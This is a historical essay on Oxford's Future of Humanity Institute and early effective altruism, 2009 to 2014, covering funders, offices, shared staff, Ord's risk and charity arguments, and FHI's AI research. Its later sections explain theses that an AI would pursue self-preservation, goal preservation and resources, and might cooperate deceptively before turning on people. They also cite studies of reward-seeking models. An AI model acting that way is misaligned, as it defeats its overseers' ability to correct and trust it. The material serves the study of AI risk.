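# The Future of Humanity Institute and early effective altruism at Littlegate House, Oxford, 2009 to 2014

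## The Future of Humanity Institute and Giving What We Can up to 2010

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a small research group at the University of Oxford that studied humanity's long-run prospects and the threats to them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005, and it closed on 16 April 2024. For most of those years it worked from Littlegate House, an office building on St Ebbe's Street.

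Effective altruism is the project of finding the ways to do the most good and acting on them, and the community around it. Its first Oxford organisation was Giving What We Can, a society whose members pledge 10% of their income to effective charities. It launched in 2009, and the careers advice group 80,000 Hours and an umbrella charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), followed in 2011. FHI and Giving What We Can had people in common from the beginning, above all the philosopher Toby Ord. But FHI began with the ethics of human enhancement and moved towards the risk of human extinction, while Giving What We Can focused on global poverty.

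### Martin's money and Littlegate House

FHI's first funder was James Martin, an information technology entrepreneur who had turned to writing about the future. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, at that time the largest gift in the university's history, as Ough recounts in *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025). Bostrom, then a postdoctoral fellow in the philosophy faculty, heard about Martin's plans from Julian Savulescu, another philosopher with an interest in human enhancement, and went to the university's development office to argue for a share. (Institute lore has Bostrom winning Martin over at a donors' dinner. Bostrom told Ough that there was no single turning point.)

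The share was small, and the first grant paid for a few people for three years. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) puts Martin's initial funding and its extensions at £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012. Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, worked at the institute from January 2006 until it closed, and he warns at the start that his history is neither unbiased nor complete.

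Sandberg remembers only three salaried researchers besides the director in the early years. Timelines' *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, a secondary compilation, lists four researchers arriving in 2006: Sandberg; Rebecca Roache, who worked on enhancement; and, in December, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Nicholas Shackel. Three was probably the usual number on the payroll.

Sandberg calls Littlegate House "labyrinthine" and recalls a collection of small university centres with a pleasant view of Pembroke College's garden across the street. Ough calls the building ugly and short of windows, and repeats a joke by Jaan Tallinn, an occasional visitor, that this would make FHI easier for humanity's descendants to simulate. In its first years FHI shared offices there with the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, which was founded in 2003. Sandberg describes FHI as incubating "inside and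 alongside the Centre". Around 2011 FHI moved downstairs to larger rooms.

### From enhancement to catastrophe

FHI's first big project was ENHANCE, which the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008. It studied the ethics of human enhancement, the use of drugs, genetics or devices to raise people's abilities above the ordinary. FHI and the Uehiro Centre handled the part on cognitive enhancement. Sandberg acknowledges that some of the early research was done to bring in money. FHI published 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007.

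In July 2006, three years before Giving What We Can existed, Ord and FHI's director, Bostrom, published "The Reversal Test" in the journal *Ethics*. If someone objects that making people more intelligent would have bad consequences overall, Bostrom and Ord ask whether making people less intelligent would also be bad. An objector who says yes is in effect claiming that human intelligence is already at or near the best possible level, and owes a reason for thinking so. Without one, the most likely explanation for the objection is status quo bias, a preference for the way things are simply because they are that way. Ord had become a research associate of both FHI and the Uehiro Centre that same year, according to *Giving What We Can*, the University of Oxford's official case study of his work.

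Alongside enhancement, the institute worked on existential risk, a subject Bostrom had taken up before founding it. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. The latter includes cases in which people survive but can never recover, such as a permanent global tyranny. On its conference website, the institute used the broader term "global catastrophic risk" for anything that seriously threatens human well-being on a global scale. Its historical examples included the Black Death and both world wars, all of which humanity recovered from.

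FHI held a conference on global catastrophic risks from 17 to 20 July 2008. That year Oxford University Press also published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book of essays edited by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. Its topics included asteroids, nuclear war, totalitarianism and nanotechnology. Artificial intelligence was one of several topics at the conference, and it became one of FHI's main research areas only after 2010.

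### *Probing the Improbable*

The conference programme included a talk by Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg about how far to trust an estimate of a very small probability. It was prompted by some critics' fear that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva, might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Michelangelo Mangano, co-author of a leading study of that danger, also spoke at the conference and put the probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017).

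Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why nobody should take a number like that at face value. A safety report gives the chance of disaster on the assumption that its own argument is sound. It cannot fully allow for the chance that it contains a mistake. Write X for the disaster and A for the argument's being sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

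The report supplies only P(X|A). Say that this is one in a billion, that there is a one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw in the argument, and that the chance of disaster if there is a flaw is one in 10,000. The first term stays at almost exactly one in a billion. The second is 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, which is one in ten million. So the total is about one in ten million, a hundred times the stated risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong. (Ord and colleagues are less forgiving in their own example. They use one in 1,000 for both unknowns and get just over one in a million.)

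Ord and colleagues used journal retraction rates to judge whether one in 1,000 was a fair guess for the chance that an argument is flawed. A statistical model of biomedical publishing suggested that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal faced the scrutiny that the top ones do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They allow that physics may have a lower error rate than medicine.

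They also distinguish three ways an argument can fail: the background theory may be inadequate, the model built on it may leave something out, or the calculation may contain a mistake. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the model failed. Its designers, who were experts in a hard science and knew that the stakes were high, expected four to eight megatons and got fifteen because they had neglected the behaviour of lithium-7.

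When a report puts the danger at one in a billion, practically any doubt about the report pushes the estimate up, because there is almost no room below it. The objection that a flawed report might just as well have overstated the danger is right for middling probabilities, but not for ones this small. Dropping a pencil and *not* dropping it seem equally likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. This answers a second objection, that the method would forbid everything because nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil is safe.

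Ord and colleagues base decisions on expected loss, which they calculate by multiplying the loss from each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Destroying the Earth would have killed about 6.5 billion people at the time, so a one in a billion chance of it means 6.5 expected deaths, and a one in ten million chance means about 650. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths to run the collider, and the chance of a flaw in the safety case is as low as one in 10,000, then the chance of disaster given a flaw has to be below 0.15%. They see no good argument for a figure that low, and ask for more analysis before anyone relies on the existing safety report. The calculation leaves out the loss of all future generations, which they say may well be the greatest loss of all.

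The weak point is P(X|not A), and Ord and colleagues say themselves that nobody has much idea what value to give it. If a safety argument fails, one is left with whatever one believed about colliders before reading it, and a physicist may reasonably have thought the danger minute. Their best real example is the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an older accelerator in the United States, which ran for five years on a safety case that relied on the fact that natural cosmic-ray collisions had never destroyed the Earth. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that this is poor evidence, because nobody would be around to observe the worlds where such a collision had gone badly. The experts had missed a real flaw, yet the corrected bound, under one in a trillion per year, was if anything more reassuring than the earlier estimates. The example therefore supports a high value for P(not A) but is little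 help in estimating P(X|not A). The paper's case still supports the narrower claim that a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ is the output of an argument and can't be anyone's considered estimate of the risk. The *Journal of Risk Research* published *Probing the Improbable* in March 2010.

### Ord's case for cost-effectiveness

By then Ord was also known in Oxford for a talk about charity. In a 2013 version, *Taking Charity Seriously*, Ord begins with a personal budget. Ord expected to earn about £1.5 million over a career and could live contentedly on £500,000, at slightly above a graduate student's standard. That left £1 million to give away, enough to justify some research into where to give it.

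In the talk, Ord compares treatments using the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a year of life weighted by how healthy it is. Ten years at 70% of full health count as seven. Britain's National Health Service will generally pay for a new drug that costs less than £20,000 per QALY, or about £2.30 for an hour of healthy life. Ord thinks most people would call that a bargain, then shows a series of charts on which treatments in poor countries are so much more cost-effective that the health service's threshold becomes barely visible.

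Ord wrote the written version in 2012, after the society's launch, although the data behind it date from 2006. *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health* (Ord 2013) opens with a choice between two ways to spend $40,000 on blindness. The money could train one guide dog and its owner in the United States or, at less than $20 a patient, pay for surgery that cures more than 2,000 people of blindness from trachoma, an eye infection.

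Ord then turns to a standard compendium of 108 health interventions in developing countries, this time measured in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). DALYs count years lost to early death plus years lived with a disability, weighted by its severity. Per $1,000, the worst intervention averts 0.02 DALYs, the median 5 and the best 300. Moving money from the worst to the best therefore multiplies the benefit by 15,000, and moving it from the median to the best multiplies it by 60. Even within HIV and AIDS, educating high-risk groups does about 1,400 times as much good per dollar as treating Kaposi's sarcoma, a cancer that AIDS patients develop. Ord concludes that ignoring cost-effectiveness can easily mean losing "99 percent or more" of what a health budget could have achieved.

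Ord says DALY weights could be wrong by a factor of two, which hardly matters when the options differ by a factor of a hundred. The bigger problem is that errors tend to be largest at the top and bottom of a long list of rough estimates. Ord allows for this by supposing that the best intervention is really ten times worse than it looks and the worst ten times better, which still leaves a factor of 150 between them. That seems enough to support the general point, but it gives less support to the exact percentages. *Probing the Improbable* gives another reason for caution about those, since each estimate holds only if the model and arithmetic behind it were right. The 99% figure also depends on what donors would otherwise have funded, and few would have chosen the worst intervention on the list.

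Some critics object that consequences aren't all that matters in ethics. Ord replies that every plausible moral theory gives them some weight, and that choosing the better health programme normally violates nobody's rights. Fairness can matter as well, but Ord doubts that an unfair distribution is ever bad enough to cancel 99% of the benefit.

### The pledge and the launch

The 10% figure came from Ord's moral philosophy. In a paper begun in 2006, Ord argued that people who judge conduct by its results should assess long-term commitments rather than single acts. It is hard to tell which evening out should have been given up so that the money could go to charity, and exhausting to ask every time. Committing a fixed share of income settles the question in advance and lets people spend the rest without guilt. Tithing had already made a tenth familiar, and according to the University of Oxford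 case study, people are more likely to keep to a less demanding standard.

Ord decided in 2006 to set up some kind of organisation but, by his own account, still lacked some of what he needed. He found part of it in May 2009, when a graduate student named Will Crouch, now William MacAskill, arranged to meet him for coffee. MacAskill had found that nearly all their philosophical colleagues accepted Peter Singer's argument for giving to the distant poor but that none of them lived by it, and he doubted that Ord did. MacAskill recalls in The Life You Can Save's *Getting inspired by cost-effective giving* that they talked for five hours in the gardens of St Edmund Hall.

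Giving What We Can launched on 14 November 2009 with 23 members, according to its tenth-anniversary post (Giving What We Can, 2019). Within a year it had 64 members, who had pledged a total of $21 million, or roughly $330,000 each. Most of that money was to come from their future salaries.

Giving What We Can had no paid full-time staff until the summer of 2012. Ord sent out the first membership forms from a dining table. The university's case study credits FHI, the Uehiro Centre and Balliol College with administrative help and with hosting events, though this support fell short of an office in Littlegate House. Recruitment took place in the colleges. Benjamin Todd, a Balliol student who cared mostly about climate change, heard Ord's talk at one of the chaplain's weekly gatherings, which offered free food. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the organisation he later ran, Todd remembers signing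 the pledge about a week later, as the first member who wasn't already one of Ord's friends.

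## 2011 to 2013: new organisations, their offices and the people they shared

In February 2011 Todd and MacAskill gave a talk in Oxford on how to do good through a career. The most memorable part was the opening, on "earning to give", or taking a highly paid job to donate much of the salary. Todd says in the 80,000 Hours interview that 20 or 25 people came and that perhaps six of them completely changed their careers. One of the six, Richard Batty, told MacAskill afterwards to start an organisation. Over the next few months Batty, MacAskill, Matt Gibb and Robbie Shade started High Impact Careers.

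Todd drifted away from the project for a term, came back towards the end of the summer and ended up running it while still a student. He hated its name. In about October a helper called Tom suggested 70,000 Hours, which won a vote. The figure came from the first line of a philosophy paper in which MacAskill estimated the length of a working life. A poetry professor Todd knew thought 80,000 had a better rhythm. That figure was also roughly right, depending on the country and the retirement age, so MacAskill changed the paper to match.

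80,000 Hours launched publicly in November 2011 and copied the press strategy of Giving What We Can, which had won a lot of coverage with its story of Oxford academics giving away their money. The 80,000 Hours story was that a banker who donates can do more good than a doctor or a charity worker. It got MacAskill onto the *Today* programme on BBC Radio 4, at such short notice that the team wrote most of the website in one night. Some listeners searched for the site and couldn't find it. For years afterwards, people thought 80,000 Hours was about little besides earning to give. Todd now suspects that university talks alone would have brought in most of the people who took the idea seriously.

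### A name for the umbrella

Around August 2011 the two groups decided to register as a single charity so that they could employ people. MacAskill, then managing director of Giving What We Can, recalls in *The history of the term 'effective altruism'* that he pushed for this, and that Michelle Hutchinson and Holly Morgan were to be the first employees. The charity's working name was High Impact Alliance. The groups also needed a term for the sort of person who joined, because the usual one, "super-hardcore do-gooder", was a joke.

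After some weeks of brainstorming, they voted on a name on 5 December 2011. Centre for Effective Altruism won by a clear margin from a shortlist of 15 that included Effective Utilitarian Community and Big Visions Network. MacAskill had been pushing for "effective altruism", while Hutchinson preferred "rational altruism". MacAskill names 17 voters and thinks, but is not certain, that the list is complete.

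CEA was supposed to be a legal entity with no public presence. MacAskill thought effective altruism was too abstract to catch on, and disagreed about this with Mark Lee, one of the voters, and Geoff Anders, who ran Leverage Research. MacAskill concedes that they were right. Todd also resisted promoting the term, and thinks he should have changed his mind sooner. By March 2012 80,000 Hours had a web page about effective altruism. MacAskill thinks Peter Singer's TED talk, which went online in May 2013, settled the matter.

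(The Oxford group weren't the first to put the two words together. Readers of MacAskill's account pointed out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had used "effective altruist" in 2007, and that a wiki had a page on "EffectiveAltruism" in January 2003. Yudkowsky thought that one stray use was too little to count as coining the term.)

CEA's founding date is 2011 or 2012, depending on which step one counts. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Our history* gives 2011, the year of the vote. CEA had a plan and a name that year, but no employees or legal existence until 2012. Its legal entity was incorporated on 23 February 2012, according to Companies House's *EFFECTIVE VENTURES FOUNDATION (UK)*, which lists it under the name it took in 2022. The first five employees, including Todd, were due to start that July. CEA became a registered charity on 20 November, according to the Charity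 Commission's *Governance EFFECTIVE VENTURES FOUNDATION*.

### Working above the dining hall

CEA's first employees did not work in Littlegate House. Their first office, in the summer of 2012, was a balcony over an Oxford college's dining hall, open to the noise of about 200 people eating below. Then they had no office for at least three months and worked in the canteen of the social sciences library. After that they rented a small room at the back of an estate agent's in St Clement's. Eight or ten people had to walk past the estate agents to reach their desks, and the ceiling in the meeting space was too low to stand under. One early donor, on a tour, asked whether it was legal. Todd mostly worked from home.

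This account comes from a conversation about a decade later between Todd and his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, whose memories differ slightly. Wiblin, who arrived that September, remembers a room above a café before the balcony. If the balcony was used until about September and then the library for about three months, the move to St Clement's was around the end of 2012 or the beginning of 2013.

CEA's first registered office was in Littlegate House, FHI's building, for more than a year, though its staff worked elsewhere. Companies House lists the address as the Uehiro Centre, St Ebbe's Street, care of Giving What We Can. This is the Littlegate House address, and a filing of February 2013 changed only its wording. A registered office is only the place where a company receives official post, and CEA probably chose this one because Ord was affiliated with the Uehiro Centre.

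### Into Littlegate House

The staff followed between July and September 2013, according to Todd in 80,000 Hours' *Review of progress July 2013 to April 2014* (2014). The organisation's job advert *We're looking for a Director of Fundraising and a Finance Manager!* (2013), which closed on 16 August, places its office in a building shared with academics from FHI and the Uehiro Centre. It is therefore more likely than not that the staff had moved by mid-August, although 80,000 Hours may have been describing rooms that it was about to occupy.

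It is harder to establish how close together the two groups sat, because the accounts describe the arrangement differently. Todd's review describes CEA's new office, which belonged to the university, as "shared with the Future of Humanity Institute", which seems to mean that they shared rooms. The advert mentions only a shared building. Giving What We Can (2014) distinguished between CEA and 80,000 Hours, with which it shared offices, and the researchers at FHI and the Uehiro Centre, whom it now worked "next to".

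The later company records fit that last description best. CEA moved its registered office from the Uehiro Centre's address on 5 November 2013. The next address on the register is Suite 2, Littlegate House, where it stayed until January 2021. Companies House also lists Suite 2 as the address of Tom Ash, CEA's company secretary until April 2014. So CEA and its projects most likely had their own suite next door to FHI's. "Next to" suggests, but doesn't prove, that the two were on the same floor.

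FHI had probably moved downstairs by then, though the date of around 2011 could be a year or two too early.

The two groups were therefore neighbours for at most 18 months by the end of 2014. 80,000 Hours was more than two years old when it arrived, and Giving What We Can was nearly four. Before the summer of 2013, neither organisation shared an office with FHI, and the obvious route for any exchange with FHI was the few people who belonged to both groups.

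### People in both circles

Of the 17 people on MacAskill's list of voters, only Ord is known to have held a position at FHI at the time of the vote. Two others, Nick Beckstead and Niel Bowerman, joined the institute later.

**Toby Ord** was a research associate of FHI, a title that doesn't necessarily imply a salary. He was also president of Giving What We Can and, from its incorporation, one of CEA's three directors. By April 2014 his ties to FHI were closer, and Beckstead (2014) includes him among its staff in *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014*. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who managed much of the institute's daily business, also reported that FHI had recently won a Leverhulme grant that would pay for Ord's work on population ethics, the study of how to value futures with different numbers of people in them. It is unclear exactly when Ord became an employee.

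**Nick Beckstead**, an American philosopher, is the clearest case of someone who worked at one organisation and sat on the board of the other. He voted in 2011, became a director of CEA with Ord and MacAskill in February 2012, and was a research fellow at FHI from June 2013 to November 2014. Companies House recorded a change to his details on 3 November 2014, which is consistent with that end date.

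Beckstead took the board role seriously enough to be a nuisance. In May 2013, a month before starting at FHI, he criticised the way 80,000 Hours tracked its impact. The staff responded by adopting a single measure, the "significant plan change", and keeping one list of everyone who had made one. By the spring of 2014 the list had 107 entries going back to 2011. (It is hard to know how many of those people would have changed direction anyway. Todd has since called the counterfactuals "super messy" and says one could have debated every case.)

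Beckstead was in the same double position when he wrote his notes on the conversation with Ó hÉigeartaigh. The purpose of the call was to find out how much more money FHI could use, and Beckstead warned readers that working there might have led him to ask easy questions. He also suspected that FHI had wanted to hire him a year earlier but could not afford to.

**Owen Cotton-Barratt** was also on that list of possible missed hires in April 2014, so FHI presumably did not employ him then. But he was already involved in its research discussions. Sandberg reproduces a photograph from May 2012 of him with Bostrom, Ord and the physicist David Deutsch at a research seminar on the limits of technological progress. Cotton-Barratt joined CEA's board only in 2020.

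**Niel Bowerman** was active on the effective altruism side from early on, but did not work at FHI until 2015. Todd credits him with much of the work of starting CEA, and tells a story of him arranging to bump into a press officer in a pub to pitch the banker story. Bowerman had advised the president of the Maldives on climate change and set up a think tank while still a graduate student.

Co-authorship is a poor guide to who worked where. In 2014 FHI published a policy report by seven people, including Bowerman and MacAskill, and Bowerman wasn't yet at the institute. No record gives MacAskill a post at FHI in these years either, though he was a director of CEA throughout. (Anyone looking for him in the early filings should search for William Crouch. The register dates his change of surname to July 2014.)

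FHI and CEA overlapped mostly on CEA's board, where two of the three directors held FHI positions from the summer of 2013. Todd, Wiblin and Hutchinson have no known FHI posts in this period, and 80,000 Hours had grown out of a student audience. The shared directors meant that FHI's ideas were heard when CEA made its larger decisions, but this is weak evidence of what the staff thought.

### Two sets of funders

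Most of FHI's money came from institutions. Its first grant from the Martin School, Oxford's home for the institutes that James Martin had funded, ran out in 2012, but FHI had secured a second in 2011. This grant provided £1.2 million between 2012 and 2014 for a programme on the long-range effects of future technology, and a private donor added £225,000. Amlin, a reinsurance company, contributed £0.9 million between 2013 and 2016. By Sandberg's figures, about 60% of FHI's money from 2005 to 2016 came from the Martin School, 20% from Amlin and 20% from private donors.

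Amlin wanted to know whether insurers were creating a danger by all relying on the same few models of catastrophe risk. An error in a shared model would affect every company that used it in the same way at the same time. This problem resembles the one in *Probing the Improbable*. The collaboration eventually produced a scoring system for systemic risk, but Sandberg still calls the collaboration "not a natural fit" for the institute.

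By April 2014 FHI had a budget of about £700,000 a year and 12 staff, nine of them researchers. More than 80% of the money came from two large projects, due to end in August 2015 and April 2016. Funders influenced what people worked on. Ó hÉigeartaigh told Beckstead that only Bostrom and Daniel Dewey, whose fellowship the donor Alexander Tamas paid for, could work almost entirely on what they thought most important. The other researchers could largely do so, but under "fairly substantial constraints".

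CEA relied on a few donors who already believed in its work. Todd thinks MacAskill raised "maybe like 50" for 80,000 Hours at the start, presumably thousands of pounds, mostly from Jeff Kaufman and Julia Wise, an American couple who were among CEA's first donors. Matt Wage, one of the 2011 voters, was another early donor. He had been choosing between a job at CEA and one at the trading firm Jane Street, while Todd was deciding whether to go into finance himself. They worked out that Wage would earn more and that Todd was better suited to running an organisation. Wage went to Jane Street, in line with the advice CEA gave others, and his donations paid for several of its staff.

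Pay started at about £15,000 a year, close to the minimum wage, and rose to the low £20,000s after a year or two. The August 2013 advert offered between £15,000 and £30,000. Todd managed on this because he had found a two-bedroom house to rent for £500 a month. A year of a researcher's time cost FHI at least £55,000. That figure includes pension, national insurance and office rent, but those extras can't account for most of the difference.

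CEA made up for some of this with interns, who came from as far away as North America for little more than a travel grant. It didn't always get much use out of them. In one early summer, an intern at 80,000 Hours wrote a long, unpublished report arguing that moral philosophy might be an excellent career, because Peter Singer alone had saved so many lives that philosophers' average impact was high even if all the others had achieved nothing. Another intern set up what became Animal Charity Evaluators. In its 2014 review, 80,000 Hours counted the size of its team, and interns in particular, as part of its biggest mistake of the period, because supervising them took up core staff's time.

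None of CEA's named donors appears among FHI's named funders for these years. Both groups' finances were fragile, but in different ways. In February 2014 80,000 Hours received £30,000 from a new donor, Luke Ding, and around that time it reached its target of a year's reserves. FHI had about £100,000 in reserves and general funds, less than two months of its budget. It had recently drawn the reserves down to keep two researchers on between grants. Its two main projects had more than a year left, so it wasn't about to run out of money, but Bostrom's own salary depended on the project that ended first.

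## 2011 to 2014: the institute's research on artificial intelligence

In 2009, the year Ord launched Giving What We Can, Bostrom began writing a book on existential risk. One chapter dealt with artificial intelligence, and Sandberg recalls that it soon got out of hand. The danger from machines far more capable than people, especially ones that could improve themselves, was a larger subject than Bostrom had expected. The chapter became a research project lasting several years and then a separate book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, which came out between July and September 2014 and became a bestseller. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. In the book, he examines how one might come about, why its goals might conflict with human ones, and how its makers could keep control of it.

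By 2010 FHI was finishing its work on cognitive enhancement because its researchers expected AI and global catastrophes to matter more in the coming years. A study group on artificial general intelligence (AI that can handle the full range of tasks people can, or AGI) discussed drafts of Bostrom's book, and its members wrote papers while he worked on it.

### Conferences, hires and visitors

FHI held its first conference explicitly about AI, the Winter Intelligence Conference, from 14 to 17 January 2011. FHI's *Winter Intelligence Conference 2011* gives the venues as St Catherine's and Jesus Colleges and describes a mixture of philosophy, cognitive science and machine intelligence. Demis Hassabis spoke there, soon after co-founding the AI company DeepMind. According to the conference report, as quoted by a commenter under *Videos from FHI's Winter Intelligence Conference*, Moshe Looks of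 Google argued that enormous data sets might lead to a statistical kind of intelligence very unlike the traditional idea of AI. Bostrom and Yudkowsky discussed how to steer towards safe AI, and attendees received an early manuscript of Bostrom's book.

Stuart Armstrong joined FHI in September 2011, the month in which the Martin School's programme on future technology began, according to Timelines. Daniel Dewey followed in 2012. Sandberg describes both as technical AI safety researchers. The advert for the fellowship that Dewey took up, which Sandberg (2012) forwarded to a mailing list that January, offered three years' work on "Machine Superintelligence and the Future of AI" at £29,099 to £39,107 a year. (The same programme produced Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's estimate that 47% of jobs may be at risk from automation. Sandberg calls it widely cited and widely misunderstood.)

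In December 2012 FHI hosted AGI-12, the annual conference of researchers trying to build general AI, and followed it immediately with a conference of its own on the risks. PhilEvents' *Impacts and Risks of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI IMPACTS 2012)* lists Armstrong, Bostrom, Sandberg and the philosopher Vincent Müller as the organisers. Only seven of the 111 participants came just for the risk conference. In September 2013 FHI hosted another conference, Philosophy and Theory of AI, where Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, gave the keynote.

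FHI also had close ties with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that Yudkowsky had co-founded and that was called the Singularity Institute until 2013. MIRI ran a week-long mathematics workshop at FHI in November 2013, and FHI hosted a smaller one in July 2014 on a technical agenda for AI safety. Most of the contact was less formal. In the online discussion *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, someone writing for the Singularity Institute claimed "thousands upon thousands of hours" of dialogue with FHI and others. The writer added that Carl Shulman had just spent two weeks in Oxford working with FHI almost every day, and that much of the two groups' unpublished work was going into Bostrom's book. The number of hours is probably a loose estimate, but Shulman later wrote a paper with Armstrong and Bostrom.

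Bostrom and Armstrong each thank Ord for comments on their papers about the goals of intelligent machines, and he helped word the questions for FHI's larger survey of AI experts. So the president of Giving What We Can already knew this research when CEA's staff moved into the building.

### Intelligence and goals

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) sets out much of the book's case for worry in two theses about final goals, the things an agent pursues for their own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of that skill could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. A machine could be a superb planner and aim only to count the grains of sand on a beach, or to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom thinks such a machine would be easier to build than one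 with human-like values.

One objection to the thesis is that a very intelligent machine would form true beliefs about what is good, and that these beliefs would move it to act. David Hume held that beliefs never move anyone without some desire, which would answer the objection. Bostrom gives three ways the thesis could survive even if Hume was wrong. The machine might have other desires strong enough to override the moral belief. It might be highly intelligent without ever acquiring the belief. Or it might be so alien that it has nothing corresponding to beliefs and desires.

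Bostrom deals with objective morality in a similar way. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about pain on every day except future Tuesdays, and argued that this indifference is irrational. Bostrom replies that the man could still be an excellent planner. Likewise, even if there are moral facts that any fully rational being would understand and obey, a machine could lack that part of rationality and still outwit everyone. The thesis is easier to defend partly because its definition of intelligence leaves out so much of what people call wisdom. But predicting what a machine could do to the world depends on its planning ability.

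The orthogonality thesis alone gives almost no basis for predicting how a superintelligence would behave. The instrumental convergence thesis makes some prediction possible. According to this thesis, some means are useful for nearly every end, so agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same means. Stephen Omohundro had made a similar argument in 2008 about "basic drives" in AI systems. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because people can find it useful to do something, such as filing a tax return, without having a drive to do it.

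Bostrom discusses five such means. An agent that still exists next year can continue working towards its goal, so it has a reason to preserve itself even if it places no value on its own survival. It also has a reason to keep its final goal unchanged, since a later version with a different goal would work towards something else. Greater intelligence, better technology and more resources also help with most goals. Even an agent built to make exactly 32 paperclips could use extra resources to keep checking the count, as long as it didn't have to give up anything it valued to do so.

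There are exceptions. An agent might change its own goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain. Intelligence has drawbacks, and an agent may do better with less of it. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt larva, which swims about until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. An agent that arrives late among equally powerful rivals may find no resources left to take.

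Together, the theses suggest that a machine built only to calculate the digits of pi would often have reason to acquire unlimited resources and to remove anything that threatened its goal. It might cooperate with people while that produced more digits, then turn on them once it expected that turning on them would produce more. In that case, its earlier good behaviour would have been poor evidence of what it would do later.

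The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible, and Bostrom doesn't use it to estimate how likely anyone is to build such a machine. The argument about resources is most convincing for an agent with advanced technology and no serious rivals. Bostrom concedes that nobody fully understands how competition between superintelligences would affect the argument.

Researchers can now look for related tendencies in trained models. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues taught versions of an OpenAI model that their grader wanted one thing and their users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in training sided more with the grader. In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), van der Weij and colleagues predict mathematically that more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such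 as seeking reward. This resembles Bostrom's reasoning about convergence, except that training selects the strategies, so the model need not work out for itself what is useful.

### Would greater intelligence bring better values?

Some people doubted that a brilliant machine could care only about paperclips. At FHI's conference in December 2012, A. Kornai took up an argument by the philosopher Alan Gewirth. Gewirth held that any agent needs freedom and well-being to act, must therefore claim a right to them, and can't consistently deny other agents the same right. If this is correct, a sufficiently rational machine would respect people's rights whatever its makers had intended. Mark Waser had argued that certain moral systems are attractors, towards which any AI would drift from fairly mild starting conditions.

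Armstrong (2013) concedes in *General Purpose Intelligence* that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. An agent whose goal is to be stupid won't stay intelligent for long, and a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to write down would cripple any agent that had it. Armstrong therefore defends the narrower claim that, apart from goals like these, high intelligence puts very little constraint on an agent's final goals.

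The argument begins with idealised agents such as AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfect reward-maximiser that works with any reward it is given. Nobody could run AIXI, but an agent with its abilities could design a realistic machine to pursue the same goal, so such a machine can exist.

Armstrong then considers human-level AI. Human goals already range from those of saints to those of serial killers, and people can work hard for ends that aren't theirs. Someone with a gun to their head puts their full ability into whatever the gunman wants. A programmer could combine the gunman and the hostage in one system, which could then have any goal the gunman part could measure.

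Superintelligence is the hardest case, because the process of building it might push its goals in one direction. Anyone who believes that every superintelligence would end up moral must believe that designers with some other goal would always fail to pass it on, even if they knew about the drift and did everything they could to prevent it. They must also believe that nobody could build an oracle, a superintelligence that only answers questions accurately. A less intelligent machine with any goal could ask an oracle which action would serve that goal best, and together they would amount to a superintelligence with that goal.

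Armstrong's argument is a good reply to the claim that intelligence *guarantees* good values. As he acknowledges, it is less effective against the more modest claim that an intelligent system couldn't have some kinds of goal. He also doesn't claim to have proved the thesis for machines that people could build, and his argument leaves open what values AI systems will have in practice. A model that learns from human writing may well pick up many human values, but they would come from its training rather than its intelligence, and his argument requires no more than that.

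Müller, who had organised conferences with Armstrong and Bostrom, later raised a different objection. Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that the case for existential risk from AI uses two notions of intelligence: general intelligence to explain how machines would come to surpass people, but only skill at choosing means to explain why their goals could be anything. If the word has the same meaning throughout, they say, at least one of the premises is false. The objection would succeed if surpassing people required a machine to reconsider and improve its own goals. Armstrong's paper suggests an answer, since it defines superhuman AI by performance, as AI that does better than the best human at almost every task. Such a machine would have to be able to discuss whether a goal is worthwhile, but the definition does not require it to act on the conclusion.

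### *Racing to the Precipice*

Even if someone knew how to build a safe AI, competitors might not take the time. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this with n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When µ is large, capability affects who wins much more than skimping on safety does.

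Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

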